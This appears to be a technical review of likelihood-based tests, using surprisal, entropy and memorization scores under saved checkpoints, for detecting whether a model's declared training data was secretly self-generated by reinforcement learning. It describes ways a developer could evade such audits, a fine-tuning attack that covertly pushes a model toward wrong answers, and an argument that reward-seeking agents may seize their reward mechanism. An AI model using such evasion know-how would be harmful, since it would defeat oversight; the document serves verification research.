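# Likelihood tests for detecting training data generated by the model being trained

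## The question: did the model write its own training data?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and these combine to give a probability for any passage. A likelihood test uses these probabilities to judge whether the model wrote a passage. Running this test on a model's own training data can provide evidence about how the developer built the model. Suppose a developer gives an inspector records of a training run that list 10,000 worked solutions to programming problems as "licensed data", such as a company might buy from a publisher. The inspector suspects that the model wrote them. The records include copies of the model saved during the run, so the inspector can load the last copy from before the model trained on the solutions and check whether they look like that copy's output. No published study appears to have run exactly this check, though researchers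 have built and measured most of its parts for other purposes.

### Why the author of the data matters

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of text, mostly written by people. Ordinary fine-tuning does the same with a smaller set of text, such as solutions that paid programmers wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes the text itself. It attempts a task, a scoring procedure such as a set of software tests grades the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

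A model can train on its own samples soon after generating them. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a setup for speeding up reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which the current weights produce rollouts until enough have finished to fill a batch. The model is updated once on that batch, and the next round starts from the new weights. A sample is on-policy if it was generated by the current weights or by weights a few updates old ("policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions). A self-generated sample is anything the model in training generated, at any stage of the run. External samples come from people, programs or other models. The 10,000 solutions are external if their label is true and self-generated if the inspector is right.

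This matters most to people who would allow some kinds of AI and forbid others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, could escape human control, partly because of reinforcement learning. They argue that a system that learns to maximize reward has reason to preserve itself and, if it can, to seize the mechanism that gives out the reward. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability of explanations and predictions without pursuing goals. They expect it to help design experiments without any reinforcement-learning agent. Aguirre (2025) makes a related case for "Tool AI" in *Keep the Future Human*, accepting very capable systems as long as none combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

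Aguirre would enforce that limit largely by tracking and capping computation, along with strict liability and tiered regulation. Work on verification deals more directly with the training data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, includes the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning among the facts an inspector could establish. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations could use only techniques from an approved list, and the draft's definition of techniques includes both data generation and reinforcement-learning algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists reviews of training data among 28 verification mechanisms. If the approved list left out reinforcement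 learning, a developer could try to get around it by storing successful rollouts and declaring them as purchased fine-tuning data, as in the scenario of the 10,000 solutions.

Knowing whether a model wrote its own training data may be of limited use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security hardware attached to AI chips, suggests that reinforcement learning might be detected from training records, but says this information "may not be very useful" until researchers better understand how training methods affect safety. Self-generated data also has uses outside reinforcement learning. In their argument for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues treat imitation of humans as a separate route to dangerous agency, so a model could become an agent without training on any of its own output. A test of authorship would therefore help enforce a rule that covers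 only one of several routes to agency.

### What the prover hands over

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a setting with a prover, the developer who makes claims about a training run, and a verifier, who checks them. The prover gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the training settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The paper's main experiments used a small language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 updates with a checkpoint saved every 1,000. The preceding checkpoint for a sample is the last one saved before the model trained on that sample.

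Shavit treats the prover as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who will break the rules only if they can still appear to comply. Even an imperfect test is useful against such a prover, because it might catch them. The prover must also commit to a transcript without knowing which checks the verifier will run. Shavit proposes running the checks on an isolated set of chips that both sides trust, so that the verifier doesn't need to take away the prover's secrets.

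A prover commits to a sample by giving the verifier its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so the prover can't later swap the sample without being detected. Choi and colleagues build on this by deriving the random seed for the training run from the hashes of all the data, so that altering one bit of one sample would scramble the order in which the model should have seen the data.

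That trick requires the data, or at least a large block of it, to exist before training on it starts. Reinforcement learning produces its data during training, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to it. A prover can still commit to the data one batch at a time. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that, at every update, records a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights before and after in a tamper-evident chain. The system then replays a random selection of updates. It slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 on a model with about two billion weights.

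None of these checks identify who wrote the data. If the verifier replays an update on the 10,000 solutions, it gets the same new weights whether a publisher or the model wrote them, because the computation doesn't use the authorship label. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking the prover to trace a random portion of the data to its source: a place in a public dataset, an outside supplier, or, for synthetic data, the program that generated it. The paper warns that a supplier could be compromised. It also mentions scoring data with a pretrained model to estimate how closely the data resembles what that model trained on. Choi and colleagues also score data under saved checkpoints, to confirm that the model trained on it. Testing whether the model wrote the data uses the same kind of score but a different comparison.

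Whatever comparison the verifier uses, it can score only the samples in the transcript, so the test can't detect rollouts that the prover left out.

### Scoring one sentence

Suppose the prompt is "How do I find a median?" and the sample is "Sort the numbers first." The probabilities below are invented, and a real model would distribute probability over tens of thousands of tokens instead of two or three.

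| Token that occurred | Its probability | Other options | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 0.5 | First 0.25, You 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| the | 0.8 | your 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| numbers | 0.4 | list 0.5, values 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| first | 0.2 | full stop 0.7, and 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| full stop | 0.9 | comma 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Average | | | 0.71 | 0.72 |

A token's surprisal, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It is zero for a token the model was certain of and grows as the token becomes less likely.

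Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible tokens at a position, weighted by the model's probabilities. For the second token it is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50. It depends only on the model's predictions, not on which token actually appears. In this sentence, the surprisal of "first" was higher than the entropy at its position and the surprisal of "Sort" was lower, and the differences nearly cancel. The excess surprisal is the average surprisal minus the average entropy, here about −0.01. It should be close to zero for text that the model sampled from its own probabilities.

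Perplexity is *e* raised to the average surprisal. Here *e* to the 0.71 is about 2.03, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity alone is weak evidence of authorship, because a value of 2 is high for a line of code with one sensible continuation and low for the opening of a short story. A test of authorship therefore also has to account for entropy.

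If the sentence instead reads "Sort the values first." and every other row stays the same, the surprisal of the third token rises to 2.30 nats and the excess surprisal to about a quarter of a nat. This increase doesn't show that another author wrote the sentence, because the model itself would write "values" one time in ten. Five tokens are too few to settle the question, but a worked coding solution may have hundreds.

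Temperature is a setting, chosen by the developer, that controls how far generated text departs from the model's plain predictions. The sampling program raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after "Sort the numbers" the model gives its three options for the next token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Low temperatures favor the most likely options, so the text they produce looks unusually predictable when scored with the unmodified probabilities.

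KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose a human author writes "the" and "your" equally often after "Sort", while the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The author's choices have an average surprisal of 0.916 nats under the model's probabilities and 0.693 under the author's own. The difference, 0.223, is the KL divergence of the author from the model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it isn't symmetric. Swapping the author and the model gives 0.193. Text from an external writer with a small divergence from the model, perhaps a closely related model from the same company, will be hard to tell from the model's own.

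### What the verifier knows and what it must guess

Someone using an ordinary detector of machine-written text, say on a student's essay, has only the text and doesn't know which model might have written it or what the prompt was. The verifier has much more information, because the transcript includes the exact weights of the preceding checkpoint and the token sequence. The token sequence matters because the same string can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the model assigns each split a different probability.

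The prompt may be the most valuable information for the test. Without the question about medians, "Sort" might have a one in ten thousand chance of being the first token, which is a surprisal of 9.2 nats. That token alone would raise the sentence's average surprisal from 0.71 to about 2.4 nats per token, making the model's own writing look as if it came from another source.

The verifier can't trust the prover's labels or prompts. A prover who wants to pass off rollouts as licensed data has a strong incentive to delete or replace the prompts.

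The verifier also lacks the weights between checkpoints. If the run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, an on-policy sample that the model trained on at update 1,700 came from weights about 700 updates newer than the preceding checkpoint. On long tasks, unfinished attempts in *RollVerify* carry over from one update to the next, so a single sample can contain segments from several versions of the model. One has to measure how far a few hundred updates shift the probabilities, and the shift surely varies with the settings of the run.

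The prover may also have used a temperature other than 1, or top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The transcript might include these settings, but presumably not for data that the prover calls licensed.

### Two kinds of error, and the price

A verifier who labels samples this way can mistakenly flag an external sample as self-generated (a false alarm) or pass a self-generated sample as external (a missed detection). Choi and colleagues define a valid protocol by limiting the same two errors for the whole transcript. The verifier must accept an honest transcript and reject a faked one, each with a failure probability far below one half.

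If the test has a 1% false-alarm rate and all 10,000 solutions came from a publisher, the verifier should expect about 100 flags, so that many flags would not be evidence that the model wrote any of the solutions. If the model wrote 3,000 of them and the test catches 90% of those, the verifier should expect 2,770 flags (2,700 correct ones, plus 70 false ones among the other 7,000), far more than false alarms alone could plausibly explain.

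The 1% false-alarm rate is the weak point. Short, formulaic code is so predictable that surprisal and entropy are both near zero whether a person or a model wrote it, so false alarms could be more common in this kind of data. The verifier would need to measure the rate on coding solutions of the same style that are certainly external. Even then, it might be wiser to treat a high count as a reason to investigate further than as proof of a lie. Shavit asks for roughly this sort of test, which takes few resources and has limited reliability but could trigger more demanding tests.

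Scoring a sample takes only one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to predictions. That pass gives the model's full distribution at every position, so surprisal and entropy can both be computed from it. Generating a 500-token solution takes 500 runs in sequence, because each token depends on the one before. Caching keeps the total arithmetic similar, but chips process a whole sequence in parallel much faster than token by token. Choi and colleagues estimate that their own new checks, run on a 1% sample of the data, use 1.3% as much compute as training, assuming that a forward pass uses a third as much as a training step. A verifier with doubts about 10,000 solutions could feasibly score all of them.

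## Scoring committed data under saved checkpoints: the Proof-of-Training-Data experiments

Scoring a committed sample under a saved checkpoint is an established technique. Choi and colleagues use it to check whether the model trained on the data the prover lists. Their method extends proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme for showing that someone did the work of training a model.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses disputes over stolen models. The prover saves a checkpoint every so many updates and records which samples it used in between, along with a signature of those samples and the training settings. For each pass through the data, the verifier selects the pairs of consecutive checkpoints between which the weights changed most. It repeats the updates from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and compares the result with the later one. Hardware introduces small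 random differences that prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any result within a tolerance. It checks the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small and a forger's errors should be easiest to see in large ones.

Attackers soon found ways around this retraining check. One method fabricates data so that retraining on it leads from one checkpoint the attacker chose to the next. Another falsifies only a modest share of the checkpoints and relies on the verifier being unable to retrain many. The basic method is still used. *SciCheck* (2026), for example, describes a system that commits to each epoch's checkpoints with a single hash and keeps only the segments later selected for checking.

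In an ownership dispute, the prover only has to show that it did the work, but an inspector wants to know exactly which data went into the model, which is harder to prove. Choi and colleagues call this problem Proof-of-Training-Data. Repeating the whole training run would mostly solve the problem, but a government that did this would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints.

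### The memorization score

Their test relies on the tendency of models to overfit briefly to whatever they have just seen. The loss on a sample is its average surprisal per token. For a sample *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorization score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out samples under *W* − loss on *d* under *W*

The held-out samples, or validation set, come from the same dataset, but the prover doesn't train on them. The jump is the change in the score across the segment that contains *d*:

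Δ(*d*) = *M*(*d*, checkpoint after) − *M*(*d*, checkpoint before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 over a segment, while the loss on one of the segment's samples falls from 3.40 to 3.31. The score rises from −0.20 to −0.13, so the jump is 0.07. The sample's loss fell by 0.09, of which 0.02 was general improvement.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each update used 491,520 tokens, so each 1,000-update segment held about 490 million tokens. On average, memorization of a segment's data peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. The peak also appeared in a run that went through the data twice. A comparison with a random data order showed that the peak depends on the order in which the model saw the samples.

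The same pattern appeared in EleutherAI's Pythia models, whose exact data order is public. It was clearer in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. It weakened late in training, when updates get smaller, and over the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest model, the jumps of trained and held-out samples almost overlapped. The trend with size is encouraging for inspecting much larger models, though these experiments stop at a billion weights.

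### Data that the prover claimed but did not use

A prover might list samples that it never trained on, for example to exaggerate how much safety data it used. Choi and colleagues estimate how many of the listed samples the prover could have skipped.

The verifier computes the jump for every held-out sample and finds the value below which the lowest 10% fall. It then counts how many of the segment's claimed samples fall below the same value. If the model trained on them, few should, perhaps 1%. Skipped samples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should. If the prover skipped a share κ of the segment, the expected fraction below the cutoff is

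(1 − κ) × 1% + κ × 10%

Dividing this by 10% gives a number that is at least κ, because the first term can't be negative. For an honest segment in this example, the ratio is 0.10, so the verifier can conclude that the prover skipped at most about a tenth of the data. If the prover skipped half, the ratio is 0.55. A high ratio is only a reason to retrain the segment, because it is an upper bound on the skipped share and doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything.

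In the published version of the paper, Choi and colleagues state the assumption that the skipped samples are chosen at random from the segment. A cheating prover has no reason to skip at random. In their simulations, which did skip at random, the ratio separated honest segments from ones missing as little as 5% of their data, and the verifier needed to score only 1% of the samples. The ceiling was too loose to be useful for the 70-million-weight Pythia model, but for the largest Pythia model it stayed near 5% on honest data even with 5,000 updates between checkpoints.

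### What the tests caught and missed

| Attack | Simulation on GPT-2 | Memorization tests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluing two runs together | Switch to a second run after checkpoint 9 | Caught: no memory of earlier segments | Very large change in weights |
| Inventing checkpoints | Real training up to checkpoint 5, then a straight line to the final weights | Caught | None in the held-out loss, which looked normal |
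| Skipping data | 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment left out | Caught | Retraining could confirm it |
| Adding undeclared data | 50% more web text, or 5% more from GitHub, in one segment | Missed | Larger change in weights; retraining doesn't match |

The memorization tests can't detect added data, because the verifier has no copy of the extra samples to score and the declared samples still show their normal jump. Choi and colleagues instead rely on the size of the weight change and on retraining, but they concede that neither would detect a modest addition to a few segments. A prover might also hide an addition by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports, which they did not test. Liu and Sharma's main objection to the approach is that a valid record of overfitting to the declared data doesn't rule out undeclared data.

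Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured the weakness. They studied companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. In their attack, the provider trains on the declared data but also pushes the model toward a wrong answer of its choosing at each of 100 updates. For each verification method, they searched for the strongest push that would still pass and counted how often the model then gave the wrong answer. They chose 100 test cases in which the model only slightly preferred the right answer.

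The attack on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, succeeded 86% of the time with no verification. It succeeded just as often when the memorization test was the only check, although the test cut the average boost to the wrong answer by about half. Proof-of-learning reduced the success rate to 0% when the verifier could replay single updates, but the rate rose to 100% with 2,000 updates between saved states. OVIG, the system the paper proposes, also replays training but compares gradients, the directions in which the data pushes the weights, instead of the weights themselves. It kept the success rate at 0% in every case. Replaying 5% of the intervals added 14.3% overhead to training.

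The comparison is somewhat unfair to Choi and colleagues. Su and colleagues applied the memorization test to segments of only 10 updates and left out the retraining that the full protocol includes. The attack is also a form of undeclared training, which Choi and colleagues had already said the memorization test can't detect. Still, the attack shows that a verifier shouldn't use the test alone, because normal jumps for the 10,000 solutions show only that the model probably trained on them, not what else it trained on.

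### Why the protocol leaves out reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning and also online learning, where data arrives during training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats the exclusion and suggests another route, membership inference, which is a family of methods for guessing whether a model trained on a given sample.

Deriving the data order from a hash blocks an attack that the memorization score doesn't address. Someone who knows the current weights can construct a batch of data that moves them in almost any direction. A prover could use this to build a false dataset that does produce the final weights through training that looks honest. With a hash-derived order, the prover has to finish the data before learning the order, and so before knowing what the weights will be when the model trains on each sample. Reinforcement learning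 can't meet this condition because the model generates its data during training.

Choi and colleagues offer an extension for data that arrives in large blocks, with a new random order for each block. It works only if each block is too large for the prover to keep trying orders until one suits. Each pass through a block must also span at least two checkpoints, because the verifier can tell only which segment between checkpoints a sample fell in, not its exact position. A reinforcement-learning batch used for a single update would presumably fail that second condition.

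The exclusion concerns the order of the data. Nothing prevents the verifier from computing the loss on a rollout under two checkpoints.

In the example, the prover's claim that the 10,000 solutions are licensed data may even help the verifier. Licensed data exists before training on it starts, so the verifier can require the prover to commit to it by then. Weights from later in the run couldn't have written the solutions unless the prover had secretly rehearsed the run, but the checkpoint from which fine-tuning began could have.

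### The jump for a self-generated sample

Nobody appears to have measured the memorization jump for samples the model wrote itself, so we can only infer its likely size. That size depends on how the prover trained on those samples.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, set out the difference in the mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every sample more likely. Reinforcement learning multiplies each sample's push by a weight that depends on its reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the weight is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (Some versions add a term that keeps the model close to its starting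 point.)

Successful rollouts should therefore have positive jumps, failed ones negative jumps, and the average should be near zero. If all eight attempts succeed, every rollout's weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A prover who declared only the successes, as ordinary fine-tuning data, would have left out the failures and misreported the training rule, so retraining the segment should produce different model weights.

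There is related evidence that reinforcement learning leaves only a faint trace in the loss. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained Qwen2-7B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on 640 prompts that included 64 problems of interest and excluded another 64. Likelihood-based methods detected little trace of membership, much less than after ordinary fine-tuning. But these methods score a fixed reference answer, which the model doesn't train on in reinforcement learning, so the results might differ for the model's own rollouts.

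A prover who wants to pass a replay would have to train on the stored solutions in the ordinary way. Here the expected jump is positive but probably small. Take the earlier example in which the model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "your" 0.2. Training on "the" raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Training on "your" lowers the score of "the" in proportion to 0.8. The model's own samples contain "the" four times out of five, so the pushes cancel:

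0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

For an outside author who uses the two words equally often, the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, a steady push away from "the". For any text sampled at temperature 1 from the current weights, such pushes cancel on average. The remaining effects are memorization of individual samples and, if the prover kept only successful attempts, a push toward whatever those attempts have in common.

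A small jump would be poor evidence that the model generated the data, because a low learning rate or very predictable text could also cause it. The quantile test could also flag self-generated data as data that the model never trained on, because samples with almost no jump look like samples the prover skipped.

### The loss before training

The loss under the preceding checkpoint is more promising, and the protocol already requires it. For a random 1% of each segment's samples, the verifier computes the loss under the checkpoints before and after the segment. It also scores an equal number of held-out samples and of training samples from elsewhere in the run. These four sets of forward passes each cover 1% of the data and use a third of the compute needed to train on it, which gives the 1.3%. Any retraining takes additional compute.

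Choi and colleagues use these losses only to measure change. They note in the published version that the quantile test doesn't need the average held-out loss, since subtracting it shifts every sample equally. An on-policy test instead needs the first loss itself, which is the sample's average surprisal under the preceding checkpoint. To get the excess surprisal from the same pass, the verifier's program would also have to save the entropy. It would need separate values for each token so that it could leave the prompt out of the average.

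Even the 1% draw, which would include about 100 of the 10,000 solutions, might be informative. With the error rates assumed earlier, the verifier would expect about one flag if a publisher wrote all the solutions and about 28 if the model wrote 3,000 of them.

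## The basic test: comparing a sample's surprisal with the model's entropy

A sample's excess surprisal is its average surprisal minus the model's average entropy. It should be close to zero if the preceding checkpoint wrote the sample. Probability theory predicts how close for a given sample length, but not how far from zero text by other authors will fall, which causes most of the test's difficulty.

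### Why the differences cancel

Suppose the model has written part of a text and gives each possible next token *x* a probability *p*(*x*). At a temperature of 1, it writes *x* with exactly that probability, and the surprisal is then −log *p*(*x*). The expected surprisal of the next token is

sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × (−log *p*(*x*))

which is the entropy at that position. Surprisal minus entropy therefore has an expected value of zero at every token, whatever came before. In the sentence about sorting numbers, the model follows "Sort" with "the" four times in five, for a difference of −0.277, and with "your" one time in five, for a difference of 1.109:

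0.8 × (−0.277) + 0.2 × 1.109 = 0

The running total of these differences is a martingale, meaning that each difference can depend on the earlier ones, but its expected value is zero whatever they were. The tokens of a text depend heavily on one another, so the differences can't be treated as independent draws. The martingale property still makes the differences at any two positions uncorrelated, so the variance of their total is the sum of their variances. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ per token, the average over *n* tokens has a standard error of σ/√*n*.

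The verifier can compute σ from the same forward pass that gives the entropy at each position. For the five tokens of "Sort the numbers first.", the standard deviations of the surprisal range from 0.35 to 0.70 nats, and the standard error of the average surprisal is 0.25. The sentence's excess surprisal of −0.01 is well within one standard error of zero. Replacing "numbers" with "values" raised the excess to about 0.25 nats, which is still only one standard error.

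The test works much better on longer samples. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.8 nats and text from an external author has an average excess of 0.3 nats.

| Tokens in the sample | Standard error | External text's distance from zero, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 3.8 |
| 180 | 0.060 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 8.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.018 | 16.8 |

To turn a distance into an error rate, the verifier needs to know the shape of the distribution. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the central limit theorem for martingales, which implies that the excess divided by its standard error follows a standard normal distribution for long texts the model wrote. In their tests, this approximation worked well for two models on three sets of text. If it holds, the excess for the model's own writing will be more than five standard errors from zero in fewer than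 one in a million samples. That figure may be too optimistic because surprisal is lopsided. A rare token can add 10 nats, but no token can add less than zero. Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about shape, guarantees only that the excess is that far from zero at most 4% of the time.

### The typical set

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that if a model wrote a text, the text's average surprisal converges to the model's average entropy as the text gets longer. Their formal proof assumes that every token the model could write has at least some fixed minimum probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰. They define the model's typical set as the texts whose average surprisal is within a small margin of the average entropy.

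A model's most likely text can be atypical of what it generates. Mudireddy and colleagues give the example of a tiny model with two tokens, which repeats its last token with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33 nats at every position. The most likely string never switches and has an average surprisal of 0.11, while a string that switches every time has an average surprisal of 2.30. Neither is typical, because typical strings switch about one time in ten.

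They then tested GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. Each model generated text by sampling every token from the 100 it considered most likely, and they computed surprisal and entropy from the probabilities restricted to those tokens. In every case they plotted, the average surprisal stayed within two standard errors of the entropy. The Llama texts ran to 10,240 tokens, and the result held even where the writing became repetitive and ungrammatical.

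They also scored two external texts under Llama, a magazine article from Harper's and a passage written by OpenAI's o1 pro. Both had an average surprisal several standard errors above the entropy. They therefore suggest a cutoff of three standard errors above the entropy, which separated Llama's own text from the external texts at about 1,000 tokens. Two texts are too few to estimate how often external writing would fall below the cutoff.

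Mudireddy and colleagues argue more generally that external text should fall outside the typical set. They assume that the model's entropy is lower than it would be if every grammatical text were equally likely. The typical set is then a fraction of all grammatical texts that shrinks exponentially with length. If the gap were 0.1 bits per token, the fraction would be about one part in 10¹⁵ at 500 tokens. But people don't pick grammatical texts at random. A person solving a programming problem writes something close to what other programmers write, and the model learned from those programmers. Mudireddy and colleagues say they have not considered the converse of their theorem, which is that text with surprisal near the model's entropy must come from the model.

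### How many tokens a guarantee takes

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, turn the same convergence into a test with error limits at finite lengths. The test attributes a text to the model if its excess surprisal is within a tolerance *t* of zero. If the model did write it, the chance that the excess falls outside the tolerance is at most

2 × exp(−*n* *t*² / (2 *c*² (log *K*)²))

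where *K* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *c* is about 8.2. (The formula applies when *t* is small.) The limit shrinks exponentially with length, but the constants are large. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a tolerance of 0.3, the limit at 2,000 tokens is above 1 and so rules out nothing. It takes about 900,000 tokens to bring it down to 1%.

A more practical version of the test counts any token with a probability below one in a thousand as 6.9 nats, and applies a correction that keeps the expected value equal to the entropy for the model's own text. Radvand and colleagues calculate that 506 tokens keep both kinds of error below 1% if the external text's excess is one nat per token and the tolerance is half that excess. They describe a gap of about that size as common between human and model text, but don't report a measurement. The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse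 square of the gap, so the illustrative excess of 0.3 would take about 5,600 tokens.

With the normal approximation and a σ of 0.8, the test would need about 190 tokens. The guarantee needs thirty times as many because it allows for the worst case, in which surprisal varies across the whole range from 0 to 6.9 nats. A verifier with 500-token coding solutions would have to rely on the approximation or, better, on measured error rates.

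### Rejecting authorship and proving it

If the preceding checkpoint wrote a sample from a given prompt at a temperature of 1, the probability of every possible text is fixed. The verifier can therefore calculate how often the sample's surprisal would differ from the model's entropy by more than three standard errors. Under the normal approximation, this happens about 0.3% of the time, so if the checkpoint wrote all 10,000 solutions, the verifier would wrongly clear about 27 of them. The verifier can set this missed-detection rate by choosing the threshold.

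The alternative hypothesis, that something other than the checkpoint wrote the sample, covers every person, program and other model. Each has its own distribution of excess surprisal, and a few of these distributions may be centered near zero. If the test fails to reject the checkpoint's authorship, the checkpoint may have written the sample, or an external author whose text scores the same way may have. The checkpoint alone is not enough to calculate the false-alarm rate.

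Radvand and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the model didn't write the text. Their limit on false alarms assumes that every other source has an expected excess at least some minimum distance from zero, while their limit on missed detections needs no such assumption. They show that this minimum distance would hold with high probability if the KL divergence of the external author from the model exceeded the model's own entropy, but that is a demanding condition. If the model's entropy is 0.5 nats per token, an author who diverges from it by 0.4 nats per token would not qualify, though 500 tokens might be plenty to tell the two apart by other means.

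The test is therefore better at refuting a claim that the model wrote a sample than a claim that someone else did. If a prover says that a particular checkpoint of its model wrote a batch of rollouts and the excess is seventeen standard errors from zero, the claim is almost certainly false. If a prover says that a publisher wrote the 10,000 solutions and the excess is near zero, the verifier has reason to be suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how often real publishers' solutions score near zero.

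Even a clear rejection rules out only the checkpoint used for scoring. Text the model generates 700 updates later might have an excess of −0.05 under that checkpoint. With a σ of 0.8, that is 1.4 standard errors from zero for a 500-token sample but 2.8 for a 2,000-token one, so longer samples would make the verifier more likely to wrongly conclude that the model didn't write the text. A fixed tolerance reduces this problem. If the verifier treated any excess within 0.1 of zero as a match, external text with an excess of 0.3 would still be eleven standard errors outside the tolerance at 2,000 tokens.

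### What the experiments measured

Radvand and colleagues measured false alarms on human writing, using 500 texts each from BBC news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and Reddit stories. For each text, they gave a model the first 30 tokens and had it write a 300-token version at temperature 1. They set the threshold so that the test flagged at most 1% of the human texts as the model's. The table gives the share of model texts the test caught, with the share caught by surprisal alone in brackets.

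| Model | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 97% (89%) | 96% (1%) | 90% (100%) |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus, 20 billion | 100% (2%) | 92% (5%) | 99% (46%) |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 100% (99%) | 72% (1%) | 100% (100%) |

Subtracting the entropy made the largest difference on Wikipedia text, where surprisal alone was almost useless. A factual paragraph leaves less room for choice than a story, so human and model versions have similar surprisal. Coding solutions are probably more like the Wikipedia paragraphs than the stories in this respect. On Llama's stories, though, surprisal alone did better than the full test.

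The experiment was in some ways easier than the verifier's task, because the external texts were all written by humans and included no code, and the evaluating model was exactly the one that generated the other texts, with no updates in between. A 1% false-alarm rate among 500 texts is only five texts, so the thresholds are uncertain. However, the test needed little text. For news and stories, 20 to 30 tokens were usually enough to come within two percentage points of the result at 150 tokens, and Wikipedia paragraphs took 50 to 100.

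### The blind spot

Suppose an external author writes token *x* with probability *q*(*x*) where the model gives it *p*(*x*). The author's expected surprisal under the model is the sum of *q*(*x*) × (−log *p*(*x*)), and the entropy is the same sum with *p*(*x*) in place of *q*(*x*). The expected excess is therefore

sum over *x* of (*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) × (−log *p*(*x*))

Rearranging it gives a more intuitive form:

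expected excess = KL divergence of author from model + author's entropy − model's entropy

The KL divergence is never negative, so an author who is at least as varied as the model has a positive expected excess unless the two are identical. The test can fail when the author is more predictable than the model, because the author's lower entropy can cancel or outweigh the divergence.

In the sorting sentence, the model gives "list" a probability of 0.5, "numbers" 0.4 and "values" 0.1 after "Sort the". Suppose a publisher's style guide requires "numbers". The surprisal of the publisher's word is always 0.92 nats and the entropy at that position is 0.94 nats, so the excess is about −0.03. The KL divergence is large, at 0.92 nats. A reader who saw "numbers" in twenty solutions in a row would know that the model hadn't written them, but their excess surprisal would be almost the same as the average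 for the model's own text.

The test can also fail to detect unlikely patterns over time. In the two-token model of Mudireddy and colleagues, which has a 10% chance of switching at each token, a string that switches at exactly every tenth token has an average surprisal equal to the entropy. It therefore lies in the typical set, even though the model would not plausibly keep to that schedule for long.

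*AdaDetectGPT* imagines a language with two words, yes and no, and artificial speakers who say yes with a fixed probability. As that probability approaches one half, the two words become equally surprising, and excess surprisal becomes useless for telling the artificial speakers from real ones, however the real ones talk. The paper's method passes each token's log-probability through a function learned from human-written passages before subtracting the expected value. With access to the model that wrote the text, the method improved a standard measure of detection accuracy by between 12.5% and 37% over the best alternative. It can't help when the probability is exactly one half, because any function of the log-probability then gives both words the same value.

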